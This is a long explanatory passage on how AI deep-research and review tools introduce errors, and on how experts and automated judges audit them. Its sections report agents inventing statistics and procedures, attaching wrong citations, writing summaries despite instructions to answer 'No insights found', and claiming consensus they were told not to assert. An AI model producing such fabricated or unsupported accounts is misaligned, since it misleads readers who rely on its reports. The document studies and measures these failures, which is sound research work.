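Even when a system finds the right paper, the model may see only an abstract or a few excerpts. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source deep research systems, MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, and shows several ways text goes missing.

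A snippet can mislead even if it is copied word for word. Suppose a snippet reads "the program detected every case", but the sentence before it in the paper limits this to the images used in training. A model that receives only the snippet will overstate the result without misreading anything. Hirsch and colleagues checked each snippet against the full document and found that 3.8% of the snippets in AI-Q and 6.4% of those in MS-Agent were unsupported. This test does not count what an accurate snippet leaves out, such as a limitation described ten pages later.

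Some systems also cut long documents short. MS-Agent's summariser receives at most 50,000 characters of a page, or roughly 8,000 words of English, and TrajectoryKit's receives up to 200,000 characters. A table in an appendix may therefore never reach the model. In AI-Q, the agent that writes the final report (the orchestrator) has a list of the titles and links of all the sources found, so it can cite a paper based on its title alone. These design features make errors possible, but Hirsch and colleagues do not report how many errors each one caused.

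Errors can arise when a model writes a summary even though the text it needs is missing. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Single to Multi*, using artificial news articles and conversations. They asked five models to summarise what a set of documents contained on a subtopic that none of the documents discussed, and told them to answer "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in up to 79% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, but even on news articles it gave the correct answer only 71% of the time. The more documents the models received, the less often they answered correctly.

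The researchers chose subtopics for which no relevant text existed, so this experiment shows directly that these models would write without evidence. All five models are now old, and the rates may be much lower in current ones. Kalai and colleagues would expect this behaviour from models trained to attempt every question.

### Passing notes from agent to agent

Hirsch and colleagues compare passing text between agents to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next. In all three systems, a searcher shortens the pages it finds, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and the orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. MS-Agent adds a reporter agent, which drafts the chapters before the orchestrator edits them.

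The usual check compares a finished sentence with its cited source. It can reveal an error but not which agent made it. Hirsch and colleagues instead compared each agent's output with what that agent had received, on the assumption that the input was correct. An agent that accurately repeats an earlier agent's error therefore passes. An automated judge, GPT-5 mini, examined one sentence at a time and stopped at the first fault:

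1. The judge collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If these passages do not fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. It removes the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*: the agent used a statement of unknown origin.
3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, although the input had them, the error is *uncited output*.
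4. It keeps only the passages whose citations the agent carried over. If these do not support the whole sentence, the error is *insufficient citations*.

Of the four errors, only hallucination misstates the input. The other three keep the reader from tracing a claim to its evidence, even if the claim is correct. Insufficient citations have the same effect on the reader as a miscitation.

To test the judge, the researchers had graduate students label 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two students labelled each sentence independently (kappa 0.71), and a third settled their disagreements. The judge gave the same label as the students in 76% of cases (kappa 0.62) and picked the same supporting sentences in 75%. Because the judge disagreed with the students on about a quarter of the labels, small differences between systems mean little. The students did not check any sentences from the other two systems.

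The researchers ran each system on 20 research questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. The differences between agents were far from small:

| Agent's task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying snippets from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising several documents | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
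| Drafting chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Producing the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The percentages give the share of sentences, or of whole snippets in the first row, that contain at least one of the errors. Agents that handled one document at a time made few errors. MS-Agent's page summaries had an error rate of 0.9%, although GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in that system, wrote them. In AI-Q, the agent that summarised the top three search results together made errors in 62% of its sentences.

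This contrast suggests that combining documents is much harder than summarising one, but the comparison is not controlled because the summaries came from different systems. AI-Q's came from a commercial search service with its own model. The choice of model also matters, since TrajectoryKit's page summaries had an error rate of 14.9% on much the same task as MS-Agent's. A controlled test would give the same model one document and then three.

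Belem and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2024 by varying the number of documents while keeping the models and the task the same. Going from two documents to ten changed the error rate by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models, and by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the summaries left out more of the relevant points. Adding documents beyond the second therefore seems to cause omissions rather than errors. The study did not include single documents, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the jump that Hirsch and colleagues found between one document and several.

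The two studies also count different things. Belem and colleagues report that up to 75% of the summaries' content was "hallucinated", but that figure includes correct points that were vague or off topic. They inspected over 700 points by hand, in summaries of two documents, and found that most errors were of that harmless kind. For news articles, misrepresented details made up 9% to 37% of each model's errors, and fabrications made up less than 9%. The documents averaged about 750 words, far shorter than a research paper.

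Two of their other results matter more for literature reviews. Points near the end of a summary were less accurate than earlier ones, much as the fabricated cardiology references came late in their lists. The models also had trouble identifying what the documents had in common. When the researchers asked only for points shared by at least two documents, the error rate rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. In the news summaries checked by hand, around three-fifths to two-thirds of the errors were points that the documents did not share. In a literature review, a model with this problem can easily present one paper's view as a consensus.

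### Tracing errors in the final report

An agent's mistake does no harm if the sentence containing it is never used, so Hirsch and colleagues also started from the finished reports and worked backwards. They first measured citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that are fully supported by their cited sources. It was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For each claim that failed, they checked whether the agent that wrote the final sentence had been faithful to its input. If it had, they checked the agent that had supplied that input.

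In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors started with the orchestrator, 14.8% with a researcher and 0.4% with a searcher, even though the researchers made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator. This is partly because many of the researchers' sentences never reach the report, and partly because the method traces each error back from the report and stops at the first fault it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator accounted for 52.6% of the errors and the reporter for the rest. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator accounted for all of them.

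The kinds of error also differed. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, about 11% in MS-Agent's and 95% in TrajectoryKit's. Most of AI-Q's other errors were lost or incomplete citations. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the agents' internal notes, which a reader cannot open. TrajectoryKit's hallucinations were often precise but invented statistics attached to real sources.

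Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the models explains this. AI-Q and MS-Agent use stronger models for the final report than for the early steps, and their orchestrators hallucinate less than the agents before them. TrajectoryKit uses one small model, gpt-oss-20b, throughout and hallucinates at every stage. The researchers call this evidence observational because they did not swap the models within a system.

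Three examples from AI-Q illustrate how an error travels:

- **A repeated invention.** A search summary claimed that a new office of the US Space Force would share its tracking data through joint databases. None of the pages behind the summary stated this. The researcher repeated the claim and added links to real articles, and the orchestrator copied both into the report.
- **A disguised invention.** A researcher made up a procedure for scheduling the size of a computer cluster, including commands that do not exist in the official manual it cited. The orchestrator condensed this into a vaguer sentence about "scheduled bounds", which sounds more cautious but has no better support.
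- **A wrong citation passed on.** A researcher had real figures on pension funds' investments in infrastructure but cited an OECD report that did not contain them. The orchestrator copied the figures and the citation faithfully.

In all three cases, the last agent reported its notes accurately. A system that checks its final text only against those notes would miss these errors, so it has to check the text against the original documents.

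The study then tested two changes to AI-Q separately, each on 50 questions. In one version, the orchestrator received the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes. In the other, it kept the notes but had an extra instruction: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
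| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Extra instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised citation recall, the share of claims needing support that have it, by about 5 percentage points and left the quality of the reports almost unchanged. The notes and the lack of a clear instruction therefore each seem to have contributed to the errors. This is better evidence of a cause than the comparisons between agents, because nothing else in the system differed. However, the recall figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so chance may account for part of the gain. About 30% of the claims that needed support still lacked it.

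### Attaching the citation

A claim can be correct through every earlier step and still end up with the wrong citation or none. One orchestrator in AI-Q correctly reported a statement from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders but dropped the link to the letter the researcher had supplied. In another report, it took figures on central banks' reserves from one World Bank document and cited a different one. With the extra instruction, missing citations fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation mistakes as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%, because incomplete citations and reliance on uncited notes made up a larger share of the errors.

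These results do not explain how a model comes to cite a document. A model might answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to support the claim, without having used it as a source. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to study "faithfulness", their term for whether a model used the source it cites.

The researchers gave the model a simple question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", and a one-sentence document. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda.") and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They instructed the model to cite the document if it contained relevant information and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. Just after the answer, the model had to either open a bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop.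 The researchers measured how likely the bracket was relative to the full stop.

To find out which parts of the model control this choice, they used activation patching. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces sets of numbers called activations. Patching copies some of the activations from one run into the other and leaves everything else alone. If the model then starts to cite an irrelevant document, or stops citing a relevant one, those activations influence the decision. The effect has a simple score:

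score = (preference after patching − preference with the irrelevant document) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

Patching activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant one gives a score of 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the preference for citing.

The researchers found no single part of the model that determines whether it cites. In the first layer, the model processes the name "Uganda" in the document. It then carries this information to the same name in the question, in effect marking it as a name that the document also contains. Although the question is identical in both runs, swapping the activations at that one word could restore or stop the citing. Many parts of the middle layers then contribute, and later layers combine their signals to determine whether the model cites.

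The citing behaviour is easier to disrupt than to trigger. Corrupting one particular attention head, a component that moves information between words, removed over 60% of it, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%.

The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss had expected them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there. They conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between the question and the document, a shortcut that may run alongside the process that produces the answer.

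They then tested whether they could control the model's citations by strengthening or weakening the parts they had identified. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening other parts to 60% of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. This confirms that these parts influence whether the model cites. But when the researchers strengthened them across the whole set of questions, the model cited more relevant documents and also slightly more irrelevant ones. The change seems to have made the model more likely to cite in general, not only better at judging when a citation is needed.

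Strengthening the same parts of the model had only a weak effect on harder questions that required several documents. It raised the share of cases in which the model cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. A literature review is harder still because it covers dozens of papers that mention the same methods and diseases.

The patching and steering show what affects citing in one small model that answers short factual questions. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so it is an inference that it cites without using the source. Larger models may work differently. If they use the same shortcut, they would treat a paper that merely mentions a method as a suitable source for any claim about it, which could explain some misattributions. The irrelevant documents in the experiment were about other subjects, so a useful next test would use a document that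 names Uganda but not its capital.

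## Checking a review with expert readers

The finished text of a review seldom shows how its errors arose. To find them, someone has to compare the text with the papers it cites, and the most direct way is to give that job to people who know the field. The work has eight steps:

1. Divide the text into claims.
2. Choose which claims to check.
3. Open the cited paper.
4. Find the passage that bears on the claim.
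5. Label the claim.
6. Record the evidence.
7. Have a second reader label the same claims independently.
8. Settle the disagreements.

When expert readers check a review, finding the relevant passage in the source tends to take the longest. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) noticed this in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* even when their readers were checking summaries of single documents. They built a tool that highlights the likely passages as soon as the reader selects a summary sentence.

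### Dividing the text and choosing claims

Headings, plans, opinions and questions contain nothing to check, so the reader sets them aside. The reader can check the remaining sentences whole or split them into smaller claims. Huang and colleagues kept whole sentences because splitting them introduces mistakes. With smaller claims, though, the author can see exactly what to correct, and each claim can have its own source. To label both claims and sentences, the reader can label each claim and then give the sentence the label of its worst claim. Either way, the reader needs the surrounding text to understand, for example, a sentence that begins "This method".

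A reader can check every claim in a short review, but long reports are harder to check fully. In a pilot by Huang and colleagues, a report could contain hundreds of checkable statements, and one difficult statement could take hours to check. Readers concentrated well on the first few claims but did worse as the session went on.

For the main study, the researchers therefore sampled 40 claims per report, using the five-point scale of importance described earlier. In their example, 40% of the sample (16 claims) comes from claims rated 5, 35% (14) from claims rated 4, 20% (8) from claims rated 3 and 5% (2) from claims rated 2. Within each level, claims that an automated checker had doubted were more likely to be sampled.

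This method finds more serious errors per hour, but the error rate in such a sample will probably be higher than in the whole review. An audit that has to report an error rate also needs a random sample large enough to give a narrow confidence interval. A sensible compromise is to check every claim that the review's conclusions depend on, plus a random sample of the rest. In the random sample, readers may also find errors that the automated checker missed.

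### Reading the source and recording the evidence

The reader opens the full text of the cited paper, searches it for the claim's numbers, names and terms, and reads the text around each match. Comparing a claim only with its cited paper tests faithfulness. It is fairly quick, and both readers know they are looking at the same evidence. But it cannot check claims that have no citation or show that a source is out of date.

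Huang and colleagues had their experts search the wider literature instead. They illustrate the difference with a claim from an older collection of scientific claims, that ADHD drugs do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study behind the claim had found no increase, but later studies with longer follow-up reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A reader who opens only the first study will accept the claim without seeing that it needs at least a qualifier.

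Searching the literature for every claim is rarely practical, so it makes sense to check every sampled claim against its source and search more widely only for those that support the review's conclusions. The results of the two checks belong in separate columns, because a claim can match its source and still be false.

The record should contain the exact wording of the claim, the passage and its page, the label and a short reason, so that another person can check the label without repeating the search. A reader who finds no relevant passage should list the sections and search terms tried. Ding and colleagues required evidence and reasoning for every unfaithful label and a web link for every outside fact, and they saved copies of the linked pages. Their software also rejected any label that conflicted with the reader's answers to simpler questions, such as whether the document supports the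 sentence.

### Claims on which careful readers differ

Careful readers can disagree about whether a source supports a claim because they have different background knowledge. In Ding and colleagues' study, one article reported that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986, and a model's summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will find the summary fully supported, but others may judge it unsupported because the passage doesn't mention the Masters.

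Most instructions for readers do not specify how much outside knowledge they may use. Ding and colleagues added a separate label, "out-dependent", for sentences that depend on such knowledge, and wrote a decision tree for choosing one label per sentence. A sentence counts as ambiguous if it has plausible readings that lead to different labels. They applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from 412 machine-written summaries.

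| Label | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | Every part has an equivalent in the document | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | It follows from the document, but not every part appears there | 13% |
| Out-dependent | It follows only with the help of outside knowledge | 9% |
| Fabricated | Neither the document nor outside knowledge supports it | 12% |
| Contradicting | It conflicts with the document | About 3% |
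| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different labels | Under 1% |

The claim that a chemical plant was "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007" is ambiguous. The source supports it only if 2007 is the year of the protests, not the year of the move.

Whether an audit counts out-dependent sentences as errors can greatly change its result. On these figures, a team would report an error rate of about 24% if it counted them and about 15% if it did not. The choice matters more for better models. Only 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, but 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous.

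These summaries were of general texts, mostly about news and sport. Research papers require far more background knowledge, so the share could well be higher in a literature review. Suppose Okafor, the invented author from the coded passage, tested the program on "children under five", and the review changes this to "preschool children". Whether the two phrases mean the same thing depends on what age children start school in that country. The reader should label such a claim separately and note the outside fact it needs. The audit can then report the share of these claims, so that its users can choose the stricter or the looser rule.

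### The second reader

A second reader is useful only if they label the claims without seeing the first reader's labels and know the subject equally well. Huang and colleagues found in their pilot that even specialists in language model research were slower and less accurate on a report about a different branch of the field. These mismatched second readers often deferred to the first reader, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. The researchers eventually recruited current PhD students because more senior researchers in the pilot had often been less familiar with fine details.

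When two readers disagree about a label, they should first compare the passages they recorded, because one of them may have missed a table. If they relied on the same passage and still disagree, a third reader can decide, or the claim can stay borderline. The original labels should remain on file, because the agreement statistics have to be calculated from those rather than from the settled ones.

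An audit that compares several systems should also hide which system wrote which text, because a reader who already has a favourite chatbot may be biased without noticing. The evidence for blinding comes from journal peer review. In a randomised trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), each of 127 manuscripts went to two reviewers, one of whom received it without the authors' names and institutions. The blinded reviews earned an average quality rating of 3.5 out of 5, against 3.1 for the others. The blinding worked for only 73% of the reviewers, and a better-rated review does not necessarily catch more errors, but blinding takes little effort.

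### A blinded test on 102 papers

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) applies much of this to research on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe thunderstorms in western Europe. Schultz had already led a published review of the 102 articles that use the term, of which 18 discuss the plume in some depth and 84 mention it only in passing. The researchers knew the full literature, so they could count what a tool had missed.

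Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) and Google's NotebookLM (running Gemini 3.5) were each given all 102 articles. Each wrote a synthesis organised around ten themes, such as the origin of the air, the triggers of storms and the points on which researchers agree. The instructions required a source and page for every claim and forbade outside knowledge.

Two experts then rated the texts without knowing which tool had written each one. The researchers gave all the citations the same format so that citation style would not reveal the tool. Reviewer A was Schultz, and Reviewer B was a specialist in severe storms who had not worked on the published review. They rated each of the ten themes in each of the three texts from 1 to 5 for writing, depth, veracity, insight and usefulness, giving 300 ratings in total.

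| Reviewer | Tool | Veracity | Insight | Mean of all five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claude | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.32 |
| A | NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.68 |
| A | Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.34 |
| B | Claude | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.82 |
| B | NotebookLM | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.78 |
| B | Codex | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.92 |

Both reviewers rated every tool higher for veracity than for insight. Reviewer B called one text "just a summary without any insights". Al Kalbani and colleagues think their instructions were partly to blame, because the instructions penalised unsupported statements and did not reward interpretation.

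The reviewers agreed on little else. Reviewer A ranked Claude first overall and Codex last, while Reviewer B ranked Codex first. Their veracity rankings were exact opposites, although Reviewer B's scores were so close that one point on one theme would account for the gap between each tool and the next. The two gave the same rating in 24% of cases and came within one point of each other in 67%. Reviewer A's ratings were 0.94 points higher on average. Two reviewers and one text from each tool are too few to show which tool is best.

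A score of 4 for veracity is an expert's impression of a whole theme. Nobody counted the right and wrong claims, so the scores also can't be read as error rates. Claude's text was about twice as long as the others and cited 79 of the articles, against 41 for NotebookLM and 27 for Codex. Reviewer A said this gave it "more opportunities to get it wrong".

All three texts were more confident about agreement among researchers than the literature justified, and NotebookLM's even claimed "absolute consensus". The instructions had forbidden the tools to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

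Checking the quotations gave firmer results. Codex's text contained no quotations. NotebookLM's contained two, both faulty. One had the wrong page number, and the other came from a referee's comment on the manuscript of the cited article, not from the article. Reviewer A, who found these faults, had rated NotebookLM's veracity at 4.2. Claude quoted extensively. Reviewer A checked quotations in the first two of the ten themes, and all of those were accurate.

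In a separate task, each tool filled in a database with one row per article, including a supporting quotation and its page number, so a script could look up every quotation. All 100 of Codex's quotations and all 101 of Claude's appeared word for word in the articles. NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 out of 101, and 52 of its 94 exact quotations were not on the page it gave. It would be useful to request a table like this along with a review, since the table takes far less work to check than the review.

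The tools quoted the articles accurately, but their databases often misstated whether an article discussed the plume in depth. All three tools identified the 18 articles that did, but Codex also put 66 of the 84 passing mentions in this class, NotebookLM 65 and Claude 34. Cohen's kappa with the published classification was 0.09 for Codex and NotebookLM, barely above chance, and 0.34 for Claude. A review based on such a database would exaggerate how much research there is on the topic, even if every quotation were genuine.

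### What the search missed

Al Kalbani and colleagues also asked five tools to search for the literature themselves, and checked the results against their list of 102 articles. Codex found 42 of the articles, ChatGPT Deep Research 40, Gemini Deep Research 16, Claude Code 15 and Claude's web version 7. Together the tools found 57. Gemini reported 35 suitable articles but named only 16, so the true total could be higher.

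Lack of access caused much of the problem. When the researchers logged the two coding agents in to a university library, Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code found 79. Before that, the American Meteorological Society's website had blocked Claude Code from all its articles, including those that are free to read. The tools also missed older work more often, finding 48% of the articles from 1995 to 2019 compared with 78% of those published since 2020. An expert auditing a review should therefore search separately for older papers and for papers from journals that seem under-represented.

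The study covered one topic, with one run and one set of instructions for each task, so the exact figures could easily differ elsewhere.

### Errors that a specialist notices

The two reviewers found several errors that a check of the quotations and references would have missed. One text described a warm conveyor belt, a stream of warm air, as bringing cooler air. Another used the abbreviation CIN for "capping inversion", a warm layer that holds back rising air, but in meteorology CIN means "convective inhibition". Two tools replaced the term "underrunning", the flow of moist air beneath such a layer, one with "undercutting" and the other with an invented phrase, "edge-of-lid escape".

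A careful reader from outside meteorology might catch the phrase "cooling conveyor belt" by comparing the sentence with its source. The abbreviation is harder to catch because its letters fit the phrase, and only someone familiar with meteorology knows that they already stand for something else.

One text described the Spanish plume as warm and moist. Several of the 102 articles do too, but in the original 1968 definition the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. This is a copied error, so a reader who checks the sentence against one of those articles will accept it. Reviewer A recognised it because the published review had been about this confusion.

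Reviewer A also noticed that none of the texts mentioned Spain's position on the path of air coming from Africa, which is central to the debate about where the plume originates. No sentence was wrong, so a claim-by-claim audit would have had nothing to label. Before experts read a review, it is worth asking them to list the main disputes it should cover.

### How many errors experts miss

Journals have tested their reviewers by sending them manuscripts with errors inserted on purpose. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed one such trial, which randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to groups to see whether training helped. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in trials of this kind found between a quarter and a third of the inserted errors or weaknesses, and training made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation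 that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

In DeepFact, an experiment by Huang and colleagues, experts were asked to look up individual claims, whereas peer reviewers judge a manuscript as a whole. The experts were PhD students who had published in their fields. Each wrote six research questions, received a report on each from a deep research system, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. Among the sampled claims, the researchers hid 143 with known labels. They had made 120 of these false by altering real sentences, and had confirmed that the other 23 were supported. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full payment.

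Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. In each of the three auditing rounds that followed, a model agent gave its own verdict on the claims, with reasons and evidence. Where the agent disagreed with the current label, the expert compared the case for each and changed the label if the agent's case was better. The agents became stronger each round, but the experts knew only that any verdict, including their own, could be wrong.

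| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Hidden claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Huang and colleagues call the method audit-then-score because they correct the reference labels before using them to score the agent that challenged those labels. In a simulation with the same data, accuracy still reached 89.5% when experts examined a random three-quarters of the disagreements in each round, which suggests that they need not examine every one.

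### Better judgement or better evidence

These percentages should be interpreted with care because 84% of the hidden claims were false. If the only choice is between supported and unsupported, a reader who rejects every claim scores 84%, far more than the unaided experts and only 7 points less than the experts at the end. Rejecting everything would be useless in practice, because it would be wrong for most of the 621 claims in the full set, of which only about 41% were unsupported according to the final labels.

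The experts labelled claims as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. Huang and colleagues merged "inconclusive" and "contradictory" when they scored automated checkers, but they do not say whether they did the same for the experts. If they did not, an expert who recognised a false claim but labelled it inconclusive may have been marked wrong, so 60.8% may understate how many errors the experts noticed.

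If they did merge the labels, we can work out roughly how many false claims the experts rejected. Their initial score of 60.8% is 87 correct answers out of 143. At most 23 of these can have been true claims, so the experts rejected between 64 and 87 of the 120 false ones, or 53% to 73%. At the end they had 130 correct answers and had rejected at least 107 false claims, or 89%, so they must have become better at catching false claims. We can't tell from the totals how many true claims they wrongly rejected, before or after. An expert who only grew more suspicious would also have improved on a test where most claims are false.

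The test set has 15 reports, and each expert checked three, which implies only five experts in five fields. One unusually careless or careful reader could have shifted the result noticeably.

Huang and colleagues also tabulated what happened to each hidden claim when the experts read an agent's argument. The totals match the first audit:

| Expert before | Agent | Expert after | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
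| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The experts used some judgement in following the agent. They kept their answer in 19 of the 23 cases where they had been right and the agent was wrong. With the agent's help, they got 115 answers correct, compared with 87 unaided and 104 for the agent alone. They corrected 32 of their own errors, but only when the agent's verdict was correct.

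That makes better evidence the more likely explanation for most of the gain. Huang and colleagues reached a similar view when they had agents audit one another. A strong agent auditing a weak one did about as well as a weak agent auditing a strong one, so the agents seemed to be limited by the evidence they had rather than by their skill in weighing it. To settle this, the experiment with experts would have needed a second group who rechecked the same claims without help, because some errors might have disappeared on a second reading anyway.

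In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared how accurately crowd workers checked single sentences written by Google's Gemini with and without AI assistance. On 280 sentences for which an AI checker was unsure of its verdict, the workers were right 69.3% of the time unaided. Seeing the checker's search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdict helped the workers when the checker was right but hurt them when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than when they worked unaided.

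Workers also improved with practice. In a later round with the same pool, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, showing them the evidence alone no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Although crowd workers are not specialists and Huang's experts resisted bad advice quite well, the safest order for an audit is to let readers label a claim alone, then show them the passages that a model has found, and reveal its verdict last, if at all.

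### Planting known errors

Anyone running an audit can use hidden claims to find out how many errors the readers miss. The auditor plants an error by changing one thing in a claim already confirmed as correct, and a second person verifies that the new version is wrong. Huang and colleagues swapped the names of two papers in a sentence about antibiotic resistance, so that each finding was attributed to the wrong paper. In another sentence, they changed persistence from "among the factors" linked to better listening scores in language learners to the "primary factor".

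The planted errors should vary in kind and difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* graded its errors from subtle to blatant, and even the strongest AI reviewers caught only 57% to 73% of the subtlest ones. Some of the errors should be deletions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had made the remaining seven by removing information rather than inserting a mistake. In a literature review, the equivalent is to remove a qualifier such as "in children under five".

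Readers also need to be given correct claims, preferably as many as false ones, so that they cannot score well by rejecting everything. The correct claims should be as difficult to judge as the others. Huang and colleagues chose correct claims of narrow scope with an explicit citation, which are probably easier to confirm than most. The person who plants the claims keeps the answer key, does not label any claims, and restores the original text afterwards so that no planted error is published.

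The audit should then report the share of planted errors that the readers caught separately from the share of correct claims that they accepted. The first figure gives a rough idea of how many real errors remain:

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors caught

If the readers catch 12 of 15 planted errors (80%) and find 8 real ones, the sample probably contains about 10 real errors. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, and Litvak points out that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble those in real papers. Someone also has to confirm the errors that the readers flag, because the estimate counts only genuine ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used both planted errors and human confirmation to test a program that looks for errors in AI papers. The program caught 60% of 90 planted errors, and people confirmed 263 of the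 316 errors it reported in real papers.

Planted errors also reveal when readers all miss the same error, which agreement between them can hide. When Ding and colleagues re-examined *FaithBench*, they found a summary that mentioned the "2014 Man Booker Prize". All the original annotators had marked it as consistent with its source, but the source gave only the prize's number, the 46th, and not its year. Either they had all overlooked the added year, or they had all filled it in without thinking. Models can share mistakes too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

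Suppose two readers each miss 3 of the 15 planted errors. If their mistakes were independent, they would miss fewer than one error in common on average. If they miss the same three, they agree perfectly on all 15, but the second reader catches none of the errors the first one missed.

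## Checking a review with automated judges

An automated judge can go through every claim in a long review, which experts rarely have time to do. It can test whether the cited paper exists, whether the paper supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. It makes sense to run the tests in that order, because each takes more work than the one before.

### Does the reference exist?

This check needs only the reference list. Real reference lists are untidy and no database is complete, so a simple database search reports many genuine papers as missing. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, describe a system that searches more widely before it rejects a reference:

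1. A model that can read page images extracts the references from the PDF.
2. The system compares each reference with those it has already verified, and passes it if it is similar enough to one of them.
3. Otherwise the system searches the web, opens the top results and has a judge model compare the details.
4. If they do not match, the system looks for the official record on Google Scholar, publishers' sites and preprint servers, and the judge compares again. A reference that fails here counts as fake.

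The judge requires a close title match but accepts variants of an author's name and papers that appeared first as a preprint and later in a journal. "Fake" covers both fabricated references and real papers listed with a wrong author, so readers need to see which detail failed. The shortcut in step 2 could also let through a false reference that closely resembles a verified one.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on 3,356 references from real papers, 467 of which were false. It flagged 444 of the false ones (95%) but also 149 of the 2,889 correct ones (5%), so a quarter of its flags were mistaken. That share would be higher in a list with a smaller proportion of false references. At the same rates, a list of 100 references with two false ones would produce about seven flags, five of them mistaken. Someone therefore has to look up each flagged reference by hand.

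General-purpose models did much worse. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 48% of the correct references and took over four times as long. When Shi and colleagues tried such models through their web interfaces, the models did not reliably search, even when told to.

In another test by the same researchers, however, GPT-5.2 flagged none of the correct references. These came from official records, and the researchers altered such records to make 2,500 false references. They consider this artificial set a good stand-in for real references because GPTZero's detector caught 72% of the false ones in both tests. But the detector also wrongly flagged 17% of the correct references in the artificial set and 47% in the real one. A tool that does well on clean entries from official records may therefore fail on the reference list of an actual review.

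Web links need a different test. The link checker urlhealth, released with *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, requests each address and, if the page is missing, looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. It labels the link live, dead (missing but archived), probably fabricated (missing and never archived) or unknown. Between 10% and 20% of links were unknown, often because a site blocks automated requests or has a paywall. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% worked or were blocked, so an "unknown" label is not a sign of fabrication.

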